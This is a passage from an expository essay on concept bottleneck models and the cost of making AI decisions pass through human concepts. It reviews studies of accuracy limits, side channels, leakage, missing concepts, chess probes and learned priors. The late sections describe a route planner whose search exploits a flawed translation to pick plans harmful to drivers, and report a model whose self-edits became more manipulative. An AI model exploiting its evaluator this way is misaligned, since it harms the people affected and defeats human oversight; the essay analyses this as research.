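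But if the assistant orders antibiotics for a patient's cold without correcting her, she risks side effects for no benefit, and resistant bacteria may spread to people who had no part in the decision. The assistant can also correct her without asking her to adopt its categories. It can tell her, "These pills won't make you better any sooner," which uses only her own concepts and contradicts the belief behind her request. She can check this by asking another doctor, or by waiting to see whether the cold clears up without the pills.

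Doctors often succeed in correcting patients' mistaken ideas about treatment. The seven interviewed for *Danish GPs' Experiences When Managing Patients Presenting to General Practice* said that patients usually accepted being refused antibiotics when the doctor explained the normal course of the illness, the risks of the drugs and their lack of effect on viruses. Many used a blood test to help show that an infection was viral, so the patient did not have to rely on the doctor's word alone. One admitted that it was sometimes easier to give in and prescribe the drugs.

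An AI assistant can follow their example as long as people can understand its reasons. If it based its refusal on a distinction that nobody had named, it could still give the patient a prediction to test, but no explanation for her doctor to check.

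## What is lost when decisions must pass through human concepts

Doctors could check a medical AI assistant's reasons if it based every decision on concepts that people had already named. A concept bottleneck enforces this restriction, but it also prevents the assistant from using anything the named concepts leave out. Researchers have begun to measure how much this reduces accuracy.

### From input to concepts to answer

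Suppose a clinic builds a bottleneck to decide which patients with infections need antibiotics. The work takes four steps:

1. Doctors list the concepts that the model may use, such as "high fever" and "sore throat".
2. People go through past records and mark which concepts applied to each patient and what the right decision was.
3. One part of the model, the concept predictor, learns to estimate every concept on the list from a patient's record.
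4. A second part, the task predictor, learns to compute the decision from those estimates. Usually it multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and recommends antibiotics if the total passes a threshold.

For a new patient, the task predictor receives only these estimates. A doctor who thinks one is wrong can change it and see whether the decision changes.

Restricting a model to a list of human concepts limits its accuracy, because two patients with the same concepts must get the same decision, however much their records differ. Suppose the list contains only "high fever", and of the next 100 patients with high fever, 80 have viral infections and 20 have bacterial ones that need antibiotics. The model must prescribe antibiotics to all 100 or to none.

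| | Viral | Bacterial | Best decision | Patients treated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fever | 10 | 15 | Antibiotics | 15 |
| No high fever | 70 | 5 | No antibiotics | 70 |

The best possible rule treats 85 of the 100 patients correctly. Their records may include laboratory results that would settle every case, but the task predictor never receives them, so further training can't help. In general, if *c* is a combination of concepts and *y* a possible answer, the highest accuracy that a bottleneck can reach is

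$$\sum_c P(c)\,\max_y P(y\mid c)$$

*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) includes a proof that processing an input can never lower the best achievable error rate. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states a similar limit in terms of information. If *X* is the input, *C* the concepts computed from it, *Ŷ* the model's answer and *Y* the right answer, then

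$$I(\hat Y;Y)\le I(C;Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a language model, the losses can begin even earlier, because the prompt may omit something that bears on the answer. If a user doesn't mention why she wants a task done, that information is missing before any bottleneck applies.

Both results concern the best possible predictor. A model trained on only 20 records is far from the best possible, and a short list of good concepts may well improve it, just as a correct prior reduces the evidence needed. The limit that concepts place on performance matters more as data and training improve.

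### Missing concepts and simple rules

Adding "bacterial infection" to the clinic's list would remove the accuracy ceiling. But a bottleneck with a complete list can still lose accuracy if its rule for combining the concepts is too simple. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) illustrates this with exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

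Suppose a shop owner tells a security system, "Call me if exactly one of the two keyholders is in the building." The list contains "Ana is in" and "Ben is in", which is all the information the system needs. A linear rule gives Ana's presence a weight *a* and Ben's a weight *b*, and calls the owner if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. To follow the instruction, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

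| Who is in | Should the system call? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | 0 ≤ *t* |
| Ana only | Yes | *a* > *t* |
| Ben only | Yes | *b* > *t* |
| Both | No | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

The second and third conditions imply that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the fourth. A linear rule can therefore get at most three of the four cases right. A rule that can check combinations of concepts gets all four right using the same list of concepts.

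Debot and Marra tested this kind of loss with pairs of handwritten digits. The models had to give the total, and the concepts were the two digits, so they contained all the information needed. But a linear rule for "the total is 7" that accepts 3 with 4 and 4 with 3 must also accept 3 with 3 or 4 with 4. Models with linear rules were very inaccurate when they had only the concepts. Another model could learn logical rules, which should have been enough, but it failed to find good ones. When the researchers gave it rules taken from decision trees, its accuracy became nearly perfect using the concepts alone.

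A designer who finds that a bottleneck is inaccurate therefore needs to know whether it lacks concepts, as with the clinic, or combines them with too simple a rule, as with the shop owner, because fixing one problem won't fix the other. A more complex rule is also harder to understand. People can read a short list of weights or logical rules much more easily than a neural network that combines the same concepts.

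### Measured prices

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, measured what is lost by using a concept bottleneck to judge pain in sheep. Farmers and vets already have a scale for this, based on changes in the face. The bottleneck used eight concepts from that scale, such as a rotated ear or a partly closed eye, and a linear rule that sorted each sheep into no pain, moderate pain or severe pain.

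Of the 484 photographs, 334 showed no pain, so a model that always answered "no pain" would be right 69% of the time. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement with the correct labels, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Always answering "no pain" scores 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. The researchers divided the photographs into five parts and tested each model on each part in turn, after training it on the other four.

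| Model | Kappa (mean ± standard deviation) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image model with no concepts | 0.609 ± 0.046 | 83.1% |
| Image model that could also consult the scale's wording | 0.578 ± 0.084 | 81.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.524 ± 0.077 | 80.4% |

The bottleneck's kappa was 0.05 to 0.09 lower than the others'. The results varied a good deal between the five parts, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán don't claim that the individual differences are statistically significant. Only 24 photographs showed severe pain, and one of the eight concepts appeared just once.

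The second model in the table also produced a map of which phrases from the scale it had used for each part of the face, but the map explained little about its answers because the phrases had almost no effect on them. When the researchers removed a phrase, the score for the predicted answer changed by about 0.0001. One advantage of the bottleneck, despite its lower kappa, was that its answers did depend on its concepts.

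Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026) found a larger gap on photographs of objects and places. They asked GPT-3 for concepts that would help to recognise each class, built a bottleneck from those concepts on top of a standard vision model, and compared it with an ordinary classifier that used the same model's features directly.

They used distillation to narrow the gap, training the bottleneck's task predictor on the ordinary classifier's probabilities as well as the labels. The DeepMind team's student models similarly learned from a stand-in for people.

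| Photographs | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with distillation | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object | 82.3% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| 365 kinds of place | 33.6% | 35.4% | 47.3% |

Distillation closed about a third of the gap for objects and an eighth of it for places. It added no concepts and didn't change the estimates of existing ones, so the gain came from combining those estimates better. The remaining gap could come from missing concepts, poor estimates of existing concepts, or the limits of a linear rule.

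Tapli and colleagues used a second model, trained on captioned pictures, to estimate how strongly each concept applied to each photograph. Accuracy on the 100 kinds of object ranged from 85.6% to 90.1% depending on which second model they used, so the estimates clearly mattered. With the best one, the bottleneck was only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary classifier.

The accuracy gap can almost disappear if nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) took concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They repeatedly added the feature that best explained the remaining disagreements with an unconstrained classifier. On six image datasets, the classifiers limited to these features used 145 of them on average and were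 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained classifiers. On two text datasets, they used about 100 features and were less than 0.2 points behind.

This suggests that most of the loss comes from the human list of concepts and little from the bottleneck itself. The comparison is loose, since the two groups used different datasets and models. The features were also named only after they were selected, and Stammer and colleagues say that a person should still check those names. If nobody could name the features correctly, the bottleneck would still be accurate, but the doctor would have nothing to check.

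### Side channels

Designers can keep human concepts and recover the lost accuracy by adding a side channel, an extra path from the input to the answer that bypasses the named concepts. In the clinic's model, the side channel might be a set of numbers computed from the whole patient record. The task predictor would receive these numbers along with "high fever" and "sore throat", and could learn to distinguish bacterial from viral infections even though neither is on the list of concepts. For the shop owner, a side channel could carry "Ana but not Ben" and "Ben but not Ana", which a linear rule could then add together.

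Nobody labels the numbers in a side channel, so people can't tell what they stand for. They might encode something useful, such as the copper content of a mineralogist's stones, or something harmful, such as a visitor's accent. The named concepts may also have no effect on the answer, because training for accuracy doesn't require the model to use them if the side channel can carry the whole answer.

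Debot and Marra measure this with the Sidechannel Independence Score. They run the model twice on each input, once normally and once with the side channel fixed at a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average. The score is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same:

$$\text{SIS}=P(y_x=\bar y_x)$$

Here *yₓ* is the normal answer to input *x*, and *ȳₓ* is the answer with the side channel fixed. If fixing the side channel changed the clinic model's answer for 150 of 1,000 patients, the model's score would be 85%. With 1,000 patients drawn at random, the measured score will be within about four points of the true score at least 95% of the time.

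Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even in the digits task when their rules were powerful enough to find the total from the concepts alone. Those models used the side channel because it was available.

To discourage this, Debot and Marra added a penalty for differences between the normal answers and the answers with the side channel fixed. A designer can raise the penalty to make a model rely more on its concepts, but this usually lowers accuracy. The drop can be small. On a dataset of 200,000 celebrity photographs, the most accurate linear model was right 84.94% of the time without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights in its rule for "young" belonged to unnamed numbers without the penalty, while the largest belonged to concepts such as grey hair when the penalty was added.

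A designer could also run this test on a single instruction. If holding the side channel constant changed what an assistant was about to do, the assistant would be relying on something that its list of concepts could not express, and that would be a good time to ask the user. But the test covers only the side channel, so it doesn't check whether the named concepts mean what their names suggest.

### Leakage

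Named concepts can also carry information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the clinic's list has an entry for "infection" but none for "bacterial". The concept predictor might learn to give 0.90 to patients with viral infections and 0.95 to patients with bacterial ones. Both are good estimates of "infection", and a doctor would read both as "yes". But a task predictor that recommended antibiotics for scores above 0.925 would separate the two groups perfectly.

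Rounding every estimate to yes or no would close this gap in the bottleneck, but information could still leak through combinations of concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, and a model could use some of the unlikely ones to encode extra information.

In some designs, the names hardly matter at all. If the concept predictor multiplies the input features *f*(*x*) by a table of weights *W*₁, and the task predictor multiplies the result by another table *W*₂, the answer depends on

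$$W_2W_1f(x)=Wf(x)$$

The two tables combine into one, and with enough concepts on the list, the model can compute whatever an ordinary linear classifier could. Tapli and colleagues tested this by replacing the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and with terms from Roman law. The linear bottlenecks still recognised more than 85% of the photographs of 100 kinds of object. When the researchers added a non-linear step to the concept predictor, switching to irrelevant concepts cut accuracy by about 25 points. Their distilled bottleneck includes this step, but they say the bottleneck still needs testing for leakage.

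Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán found a similar problem when they stopped training the sheep model on labels for the individual concepts. Its accuracy at identifying the concepts fell from 80.1% to 10.9%, while its agreement about pain stayed the same. All the information still passed through eight numbers with names such as "ear rotated", but the names no longer described the numbers.

Even the figure of 80.1% needs careful interpretation, because most sheep have relaxed ears and open eyes. A model that always named the most common state for each part of the face would have been right 86.9% of the time. Better evidence that the bottleneck had learned its concepts is that it found 52.5% of the rotated ears, although only 9.1% of ears were rotated. In a related criticism of the field, Panousis and Marcos (2026) found in *Clarity* that bottlenecks often achieved high accuracy at the expense of precision,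 which is the share of the concepts a model marks as present that are actually present.

The most thorough check so far used CUB, the collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species on which researchers usually test concept bottleneck models. Its concepts include the shape of the beak and the colour of the wings. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several kinds of classifier could identify the species from human annotations of these concepts alone. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas the reported accuracy of widely used bottleneck models is more than 70%.

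That 37.5% is only an approximate ceiling, because a single online worker annotated each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a model may detect differences of degree that yes-or-no labels don't record. But the gap is so large that Saralajew and colleagues looked for other sources of information.

One popular design represents each concept with a set of numbers as well as a visible score, and the task predictor uses the set of numbers. With the usual training labels, this model correctly identified 76.9% of the birds in photographs, while a classifier given only the visible scores identified 69.7%. With labels made separately for each photograph, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%.

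The scores also carried a good deal of information about the species as a whole. When each score could depend on the entire photograph, a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores 72% of the time. Restricting each score to a patch 33 pixels square reduced this to 43%, close to the accuracy the human annotations allow. Training the patch-based model on species and concepts together raised the figure to 55% but lowered its accuracy on the concepts from 90.4% to 70.6%.

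The standard concept labels encourage a model to recognise the species in a photograph and fill in its typical features. To reduce noise, researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same concepts, decided by majority vote. A photograph of a red-tailed species is then labelled as showing a red tail even if the tail is out of the frame. These shared labels match the annotations for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, but a model that relies on the species can match the shared labels much more often than that.

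This undermines one of the main reasons for having a bottleneck. In another test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. The concept's score in the model with the longer sets of numbers fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random part. Yet the predicted species changed 19.4% of the time. Someone who looked at the beak and corrected the score for "curved beak" would be changing a number that the model partly used for something else, with unpredictable results.

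Leakage can sometimes help. If the clinic's list is incomplete, a leaky estimate of "infection" could get some patients the right treatment. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be useful, but argue that people should find out where it comes from before crediting a model's accuracy to its concepts. Leakage also means that a reported accuracy gap between a bottleneck and an ordinary classifier may understate what is lost by relying on human concepts, because the bottleneck may be using information that the concepts were supposed to exclude.

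### Finding a missing concept

Designers can try to find out which concepts the list lacks instead of letting unnamed information through. One clue, described by Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) in *Concept frustration*, is that a missing concept can make the known ones seem to contradict each other.

Someone who believes that the Earth is flat might navigate by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But suppose she is on the equator, about 10,000 kilometres from each pole, and a submarine takes her 10 kilometres straight down. If she measures distance along a sphere at her new depth, both poles are now about 16 kilometres closer. She can't explain this with her two concepts because they leave out depth, and on a flat Earth going down would not change either distance.

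One distance usually grows as the other shrinks. But both tend to shrink as depth grows, which implies that they should rise and fall together. Parisini and colleagues call this conflict between the signs of the relationships concept frustration.

To look for it in a neural network, they find the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to each named concept, and use a sparse autoencoder to find other, unnamed directions. Many of these have nothing to do with the task. The researchers therefore train an unconstrained classifier on the same task and compare directions according to how they affect its answers:

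$$S(u,v)=\frac{u^{\top}Fv}{\sqrt{(u^{\top}Fu)(v^{\top}Fv)}},\qquad F=\text{average of } p(1-p)\,gg^{\top}$$

Here *p* is the classifier's probability for one of two answers, and *g* is the direction that raises the log-odds of that answer fastest. The average covers inputs on which the classifier is undecided. Two named concepts *q*₁ and *q*₂ are frustrated by an unnamed direction *d* if

$$\text{sign}\,S(q_1,q_2)\ne\text{sign}\big[S(q_1,d)\,S(q_2,d)\big]$$

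For the traveller, the left side is negative, while the right side is positive because it is a product of two negatives. In 50 simulations of each world, frustration by this measure was significantly higher on the round Earth than on the flat one. A simpler measure, which compared directions without considering their effect on the answer, did not distinguish the two worlds.

The researchers also worked out what a missing concept costs. In a simplified model where concepts are normally distributed and add up to determine a yes-or-no answer, the best accuracy with only the named concepts is

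$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\text{variation the named concepts predict}}{\text{variation they do not}}}$$

Suppose a named and an unnamed concept count equally towards the answer, and the part of the unnamed concept that is independent of the named one varies as much as the named one does. If the two concepts are unrelated, the best accuracy using the named concept alone is 75%. If the unnamed concept tends to rise by half a unit when the named one rises by a unit, the named concept carries information about both, and accuracy can reach 81%. If the unnamed concept tends to fall by half a unit instead, it partly cancels the named concept's effect, and the limit is 65%. The accuracy lost by leaving out a concept therefore depends on how it relates to the concepts that remain.

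Parisini and colleagues also tested the method on real data. In a collection of 28,000 headlines, some of them sarcastic, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but strong feeling can occur with either. A bottleneck that used only positive and negative sentiment had more frustration than one that also included strength of feeling. A test with photographs of gulls and terns gave a similar result. Both differences were only just statistically significant, and in each case the researchers already knew which concept was missing.

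The method would be more useful to a designer who does not know what is missing, but it would not detect every missing concept. Leaving out a concept unrelated to the named ones, as copper content might be to colour and size, would lower accuracy without causing a contradiction. When the method does find something, it finds a direction in a network, and someone still has to work out that the direction stands for depth.

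### Skills that outgrow human concepts

People learned the idea of depth easily enough. A system that is better than any person at some task may depend on many distinctions that nobody has named, and researchers can use chess to look for them.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer neural network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They took positions that experts had labelled with six ideas from chess teaching, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away). They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a layer's activity whether a position illustrated a given idea.

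In the second and fifth layers, the best kind of probe was right about 80% to 85% of the time for the clearest concepts. By the fifteenth layer, its accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from the ones that match human thinking.

They also tested Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-row pieces start in a random order, so memorised openings are no use. When they trained the best kind of probe on ordinary chess and tested it on 240 Chess960 positions, its accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. The network itself also plays much worse at Chess960. Both results suggest that the network depends partly on familiar patterns.

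The drop between layers is weaker evidence for alien concepts than it appears. The early layers are close to the raw position, so a probe may be able to work out where the knights and pawns are from the position itself. The last layers only have to produce a move, so the network might use a concept halfway through and then discard it. It might also store the concept in a form that these probes can't read. The study also compared layers within one network. To show that human concepts limit how well a network plays, researchers would have to compare networks that differ in how much they rely on those concepts.

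A bottleneck would limit play if its list of concepts were short. A player that received only six yes-or-no concepts could distinguish at most 64 kinds of chess position. It is less clear whether any list that people could write would be long enough.

The history of computer Go suggests that human knowledge can be a handicap. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had begun by learning from human games. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods using more computing power had eventually overtaken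 those systems.

Brian Cheung's *Beneficial Misalignment* (2026), a post on the website of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, applies a similar argument to representations. Many researchers judge a neural network by how closely its activity resembles a brain's. Cheung thinks this makes sense while machines are no better than people, because resembling a competent system is a fair sign of competence. In his view, the resemblance becomes a constraint for a machine that could surpass people. He recommends that researchers align outcomes, such as cures and discoveries, and let the representations differ.

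His main example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee in 2016, which a human had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing and which helped AlphaGo win. But AlphaGo had a human prior, because it learned from human games before it improved by playing against itself. The prior made the move improbable but didn't rule it out, and AlphaGo chose it after searching through possible continuations. The example is therefore a good argument against a hard prior, such as a bottleneck that allows only moves a human expert might consider, but a weaker argument against a soft prior like AlphaGo's.

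Cheung's proposal also needs someone to say which outcomes count. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a system can discover strange new concepts and find out whether they help. No such rule determines whether an assistant has made a wedding speech "a bit warmer" or cleared out the right drafts. The person who asked has to judge that, using her own concepts.

### From birds and board games to instructions

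The studies of classifiers probably exaggerate the cost for everyday instructions in one way. A list of 112 features with English names is bound to miss something about a species, because species aren't defined by such features. But an instruction comes from a person who already has the concepts it uses. When a user asks for "the friendly emails", a list that includes "friendly" may be all the interpreter needs.

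In one way, results from bird classifiers understate what is lost when instructions must pass through human concepts. A bird classifier gives one of 200 answers, whereas people constantly combine concepts into new requests, and a list of the concepts present does not record how they fit together. "Tell Ana that Ben is late" and "Tell Ben that Ana is late" involve the same people, action and idea of lateness. A bottleneck with only those entries would have to treat the two messages alike. The designer could add entries for who receives the message and who is late, but other instructions would need other roles.

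Some bottlenecks are now built into language models, which is closer to the problem of interpreting instructions. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds a layer of named concepts to an existing model and reports that the result matches ordinary models at classifying and generating text in several settings. But according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), the design also has a parallel path without named concepts, and training removes concept-related information from that path. The model's performance therefore does not show that the named concepts alone were enough.

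The company Guide Labs has gone further in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, which describes a module that forces every prediction through concepts people can interpret. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that a model of this kind, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), performs close to models trained on two to seven times as much data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) puts the vocabulary at more than 100,000 concepts, and the company hopes to reach millions.

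That is good evidence that a very large bottleneck can support a capable language model. It shows less clearly how much capability is lost, because the models used for comparison differ in other ways too. A fairer test would be to train two models on the same data, one with the bottleneck and one without, and compare them on both ordinary and unusual instructions. A very large bottleneck is also harder for people to check. A doctor can read 20 concepts before approving a decision, but nobody can read 100,000, so people would have to rely on the few that mattered most in each case.

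The evidence from games bears mainly on how a system carries out an instruction after correctly interpreting it. Suppose the manager of a delivery company asks for "faster routes that don't make the drivers' days worse". The system's route planner could use traffic patterns that nobody has named, much as AlphaGo Zero used concepts it had learned from self-play. Restricting the planner to a list of human concepts might make the routes slower without helping anyone.

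A designer could therefore apply the bottleneck only to the part that interprets the request, and not to the part that plans the routes. But the two parts can't be entirely separate. Someone or something has to check whether the new routes make the drivers' days worse, through missed lunches, late finishes or streets where they can't park. The planner's own patterns might predict delivery times perfectly without distinguishing a lunch break from a traffic jam. So the system has to translate the plan into terms the manager and drivers would recognise before it sends the drivers out.

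## Alternatives to a fixed human prior

The manager of the delivery company has alternatives to a system with built-in human concepts. She could use an ordinary language model, which learned its concepts from text, or a system that interprets her request using human concepts but plans the routes using its own. Her staff could also try to learn some of the planner's concepts. Each option avoids some drawbacks of an explicit prior but introduces others.

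### Relying on a learned prior

A language model doesn't need a hand-written list of concepts, so no distinction is lost because someone left it off. But a learned prior can differ from people's concepts without anyone noticing. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, looked for such differences in words like "enthusiastic" and "witty", which are common in requests but hard to define. They built one table of which words have similar effects on a model's writing and another of which words people expect to have similar effects, then looked for word pairs on which the tables differed.

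To measure the effect of "enthusiastic", they had a model write an enthusiastic article on some topic. They then took the same request without the word and calculated which change to the model's representation of it would most increase the probability of the enthusiastic article. If *x* is the plain request, *e*(*x*) the numbers that represent part of it inside the model, and *o*ᵥᵥ the article written with the word *w*, that change is the gradient

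$$\Delta_w=\nabla_{e(x)}\log P(o_w\mid x)$$

They averaged this over 100 requests. Two words have similar effects on the model if their averages point in nearly the same direction.

For the table of expectations, online annotators judged whether asking for one quality should also produce another. Three people judged each pair of qualities, and only unanimous answers counted. When the tables disagreed, the researchers had the model write 100 pieces with the word for the requested quality in the prompt and 100 without it, and GPT-4 compared them in pairs to judge which showed more of the unexpected quality. GPT-4 rated Llama 3 8B's enthusiastic pieces more dishonest than its plain ones 97% of the time. One enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope's latest findings announced water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars. GPT-4 rated Mistral 7B's witty pieces more disrespectful than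 its plain ones 98% of the time.

The researchers compared these pairs with others that they chose from people's expectations alone, without looking at the model.

| Model | Unexpected quality increased, pairs chosen with both tables | Unexpected quality increased, pairs chosen from expectations alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 66.5% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.7% | 48.1% |

If a word had no effect on some quality, a judge choosing between two articles would pick the one written with that word about half the time, or less often if ties were allowed. The right-hand column is therefore roughly what we would expect from unrelated words, while the middle column shows a real effect. But the method searches for the worst pairs, so these figures don't measure how often the models misread ordinary requests. Both models are also small, and newer ones have since replaced them.

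Some of these gaps may arise because people don't always write the way they think an instruction should be followed. Advertisers often exaggerate when they write enthusiastically, and a model trained on their copy could learn to do the same. The annotators, however, said what they thought "enthusiastic" should do to an article. An explicit prior built from such judgments would reflect people's expectations rather than the habits a model learns from their writing.

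A gap can also spread from one model to the next. Some developers have a model edit its own answers to fit a written set of principles, then train on the edited answers. Jones and colleagues tested Mistral and Llama on phrases from the principles Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. When Mistral edited its answers to support the "value of freedom", they became more manipulative 85% of the time. Training on those answers would teach the next model to associate freedom with manipulation.

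Language models partly agree with people about which things belong together. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with data from three psychology studies of the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They sorted each model's representations into as many clusters as people had categories, and measured the match on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models typically reached about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

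The models did worse on typicality. The researchers checked whether a model's representation of "robin" was closer to "bird" than its representation of "penguin" was, and compared the results with people's ratings. In the input layer, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. A weak correlation could help when a user asks for all the bird photos in an archive, because the model may be less likely to leave out the penguins, but it could be a drawback when she asks for a picture of "a bird" and expects something like a robin. However, the test compared representations of words, and a model might still rank birds as people do when asked. The study also left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the test required access to internal representations.

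Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do. They scored a set of clusters by

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\times(\text{average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster})$$

where *I*(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is. A lower score means a better balance between using few bits and keeping similar items together. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But the clustering method chooses clusters that keep those distances small, and nobody designed human categories to be compact inside a neural network. The result is therefore weak evidence that people and models organise concepts for different purposes.

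An explicit prior is harder to inspect than it looks, because leakage makes a bottleneck's list of concepts a less reliable guide to what the model uses. Designers therefore have to test both explicit and implicit priors on examples. Choosing a human standard for those tests raises some of the same problems as building human concepts into the system. Jones and colleagues, for example, used ten annotators and required unanimous answers, which excluded words that people understand differently.

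Which prior is easier to revise depends on who wants the change. A mineralogist can tell a language model, "By green I mean stones that contain copper," and it will probably adjust at once. The designers of a bottleneck would have to add the concept, label examples and retrain the model to get the same result. But a designer who wants to change a concept for every user can edit a list or a ranking rule and know what has changed. For language models, Jones and colleagues suggest replacing "enthusiastic" with "energetic" in a developer's standing instructions, or training on articles that are both enthusiastic and honest. The training might change the effects of other words, so the developer would need to repeat the comparison afterwards.

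A learned prior mainly avoids the loss of ability caused by a fixed list of human concepts. Human bias, unequal weight for different cultures and uncorrected users remain problems.

### Reading in human concepts and planning in others

The delivery company could instead use human concepts only to interpret the manager's request for faster routes that don't make the drivers' days worse. If she wrongly believes that a bridge is closed, the system can use that belief to work out what she means and still plan with the real map. This design needs translation in both directions, because the planner has to receive the goal in its own terms and someone has to be able to check the finished plan in human terms. A side channel, by contrast, lets unnamed information reach the answer without translation.

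John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary system that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could predict every word the drivers say, but it never reasons about drivers, lunches or bad days, so someone would have to specify in terms of fields what makes a day worse. Lewis faced a similar problem when he tried to define cats and puddles in the language of physics.

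A system this good at prediction could work out what the drivers would say if asked about their day, as long as real drivers also answer and their answers can correct it. It is less reliable for unusual plans that no driver has judged. Many rules about fields would fit all the drivers' past answers but disagree about new cases, just as plus and quus agree on small sums. One rule might track whether a driver's day was bad, and another whether he would tell his manager it was.

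The planner's search makes this worse. Suppose the translation works for 999 plans in 1,000 but makes the remaining one, which is terrible for the drivers, look better than any good plan. If the planner compares many independently chosen plans and picks the one with the highest rating, it picks a terrible plan whenever they include one.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a terrible plan |
|---|---|
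| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

A translation could therefore pass a test on a few dozen ordinary plans and still fail almost every time the planner used it. A more powerful planner would need a more accurate translation.

Researchers disagree about whether human concepts can be translated accurately into an AI system's terms. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces much of his disagreement with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds, including AI systems, would arrive at many of the same concepts because those concepts summarise the world well. If the hypothesis is true, most human concepts have a fairly short translation into a powerful system's terms. If it fails badly, such a system could not reliably follow instructions as people meant them, and people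 could not reliably interpret its reasoning. Wentworth gives roughly a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right to reject the hypothesis. He thinks the likelier problem is that a translation exists but is very long, so designers would have to specify it very precisely.

Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's makeup. His example is "easy to understand", which might have no counterpart in a system that doesn't experience effort. He puts human values in this group, along with corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). If he is right, the planner could translate "faster" well and "worse days" badly. Another reader of the post argued that a system that predicts people would need to represent their values, because treating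 people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. But a planner could represent those values and use them only to predict complaints.

Chess provides some evidence for the more optimistic view. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its internal activity. So a system can arrive at human concepts without copying people, at least when it faces the same problem as they do. But AlphaZero and human players have the same board, rules and aim, and none of the rules depends on how anyone feels. And even if a concept can be detected accurately in typical positions, there may still be rare errors that a search would find.

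Separating interpretation from planning avoids most of the loss of ability, but the part that reads the request still has human biases, and someone still has to decide whose concepts it uses. The manager can reduce the added risk of mistranslation by having a person review the chosen plan. If a reviewer caught nine terrible plans in ten, the risk with 1,000 plans would fall from 63% to about 6%. But a reviewer can only catch problems she can recognise, and the planner may be using patterns she has never learned.

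### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever imagined an AI finding a cause of early deaths that fits no human category. They suggest two ways to deal with such concepts when ordinary translation fails because people have no concept with the same meaning.

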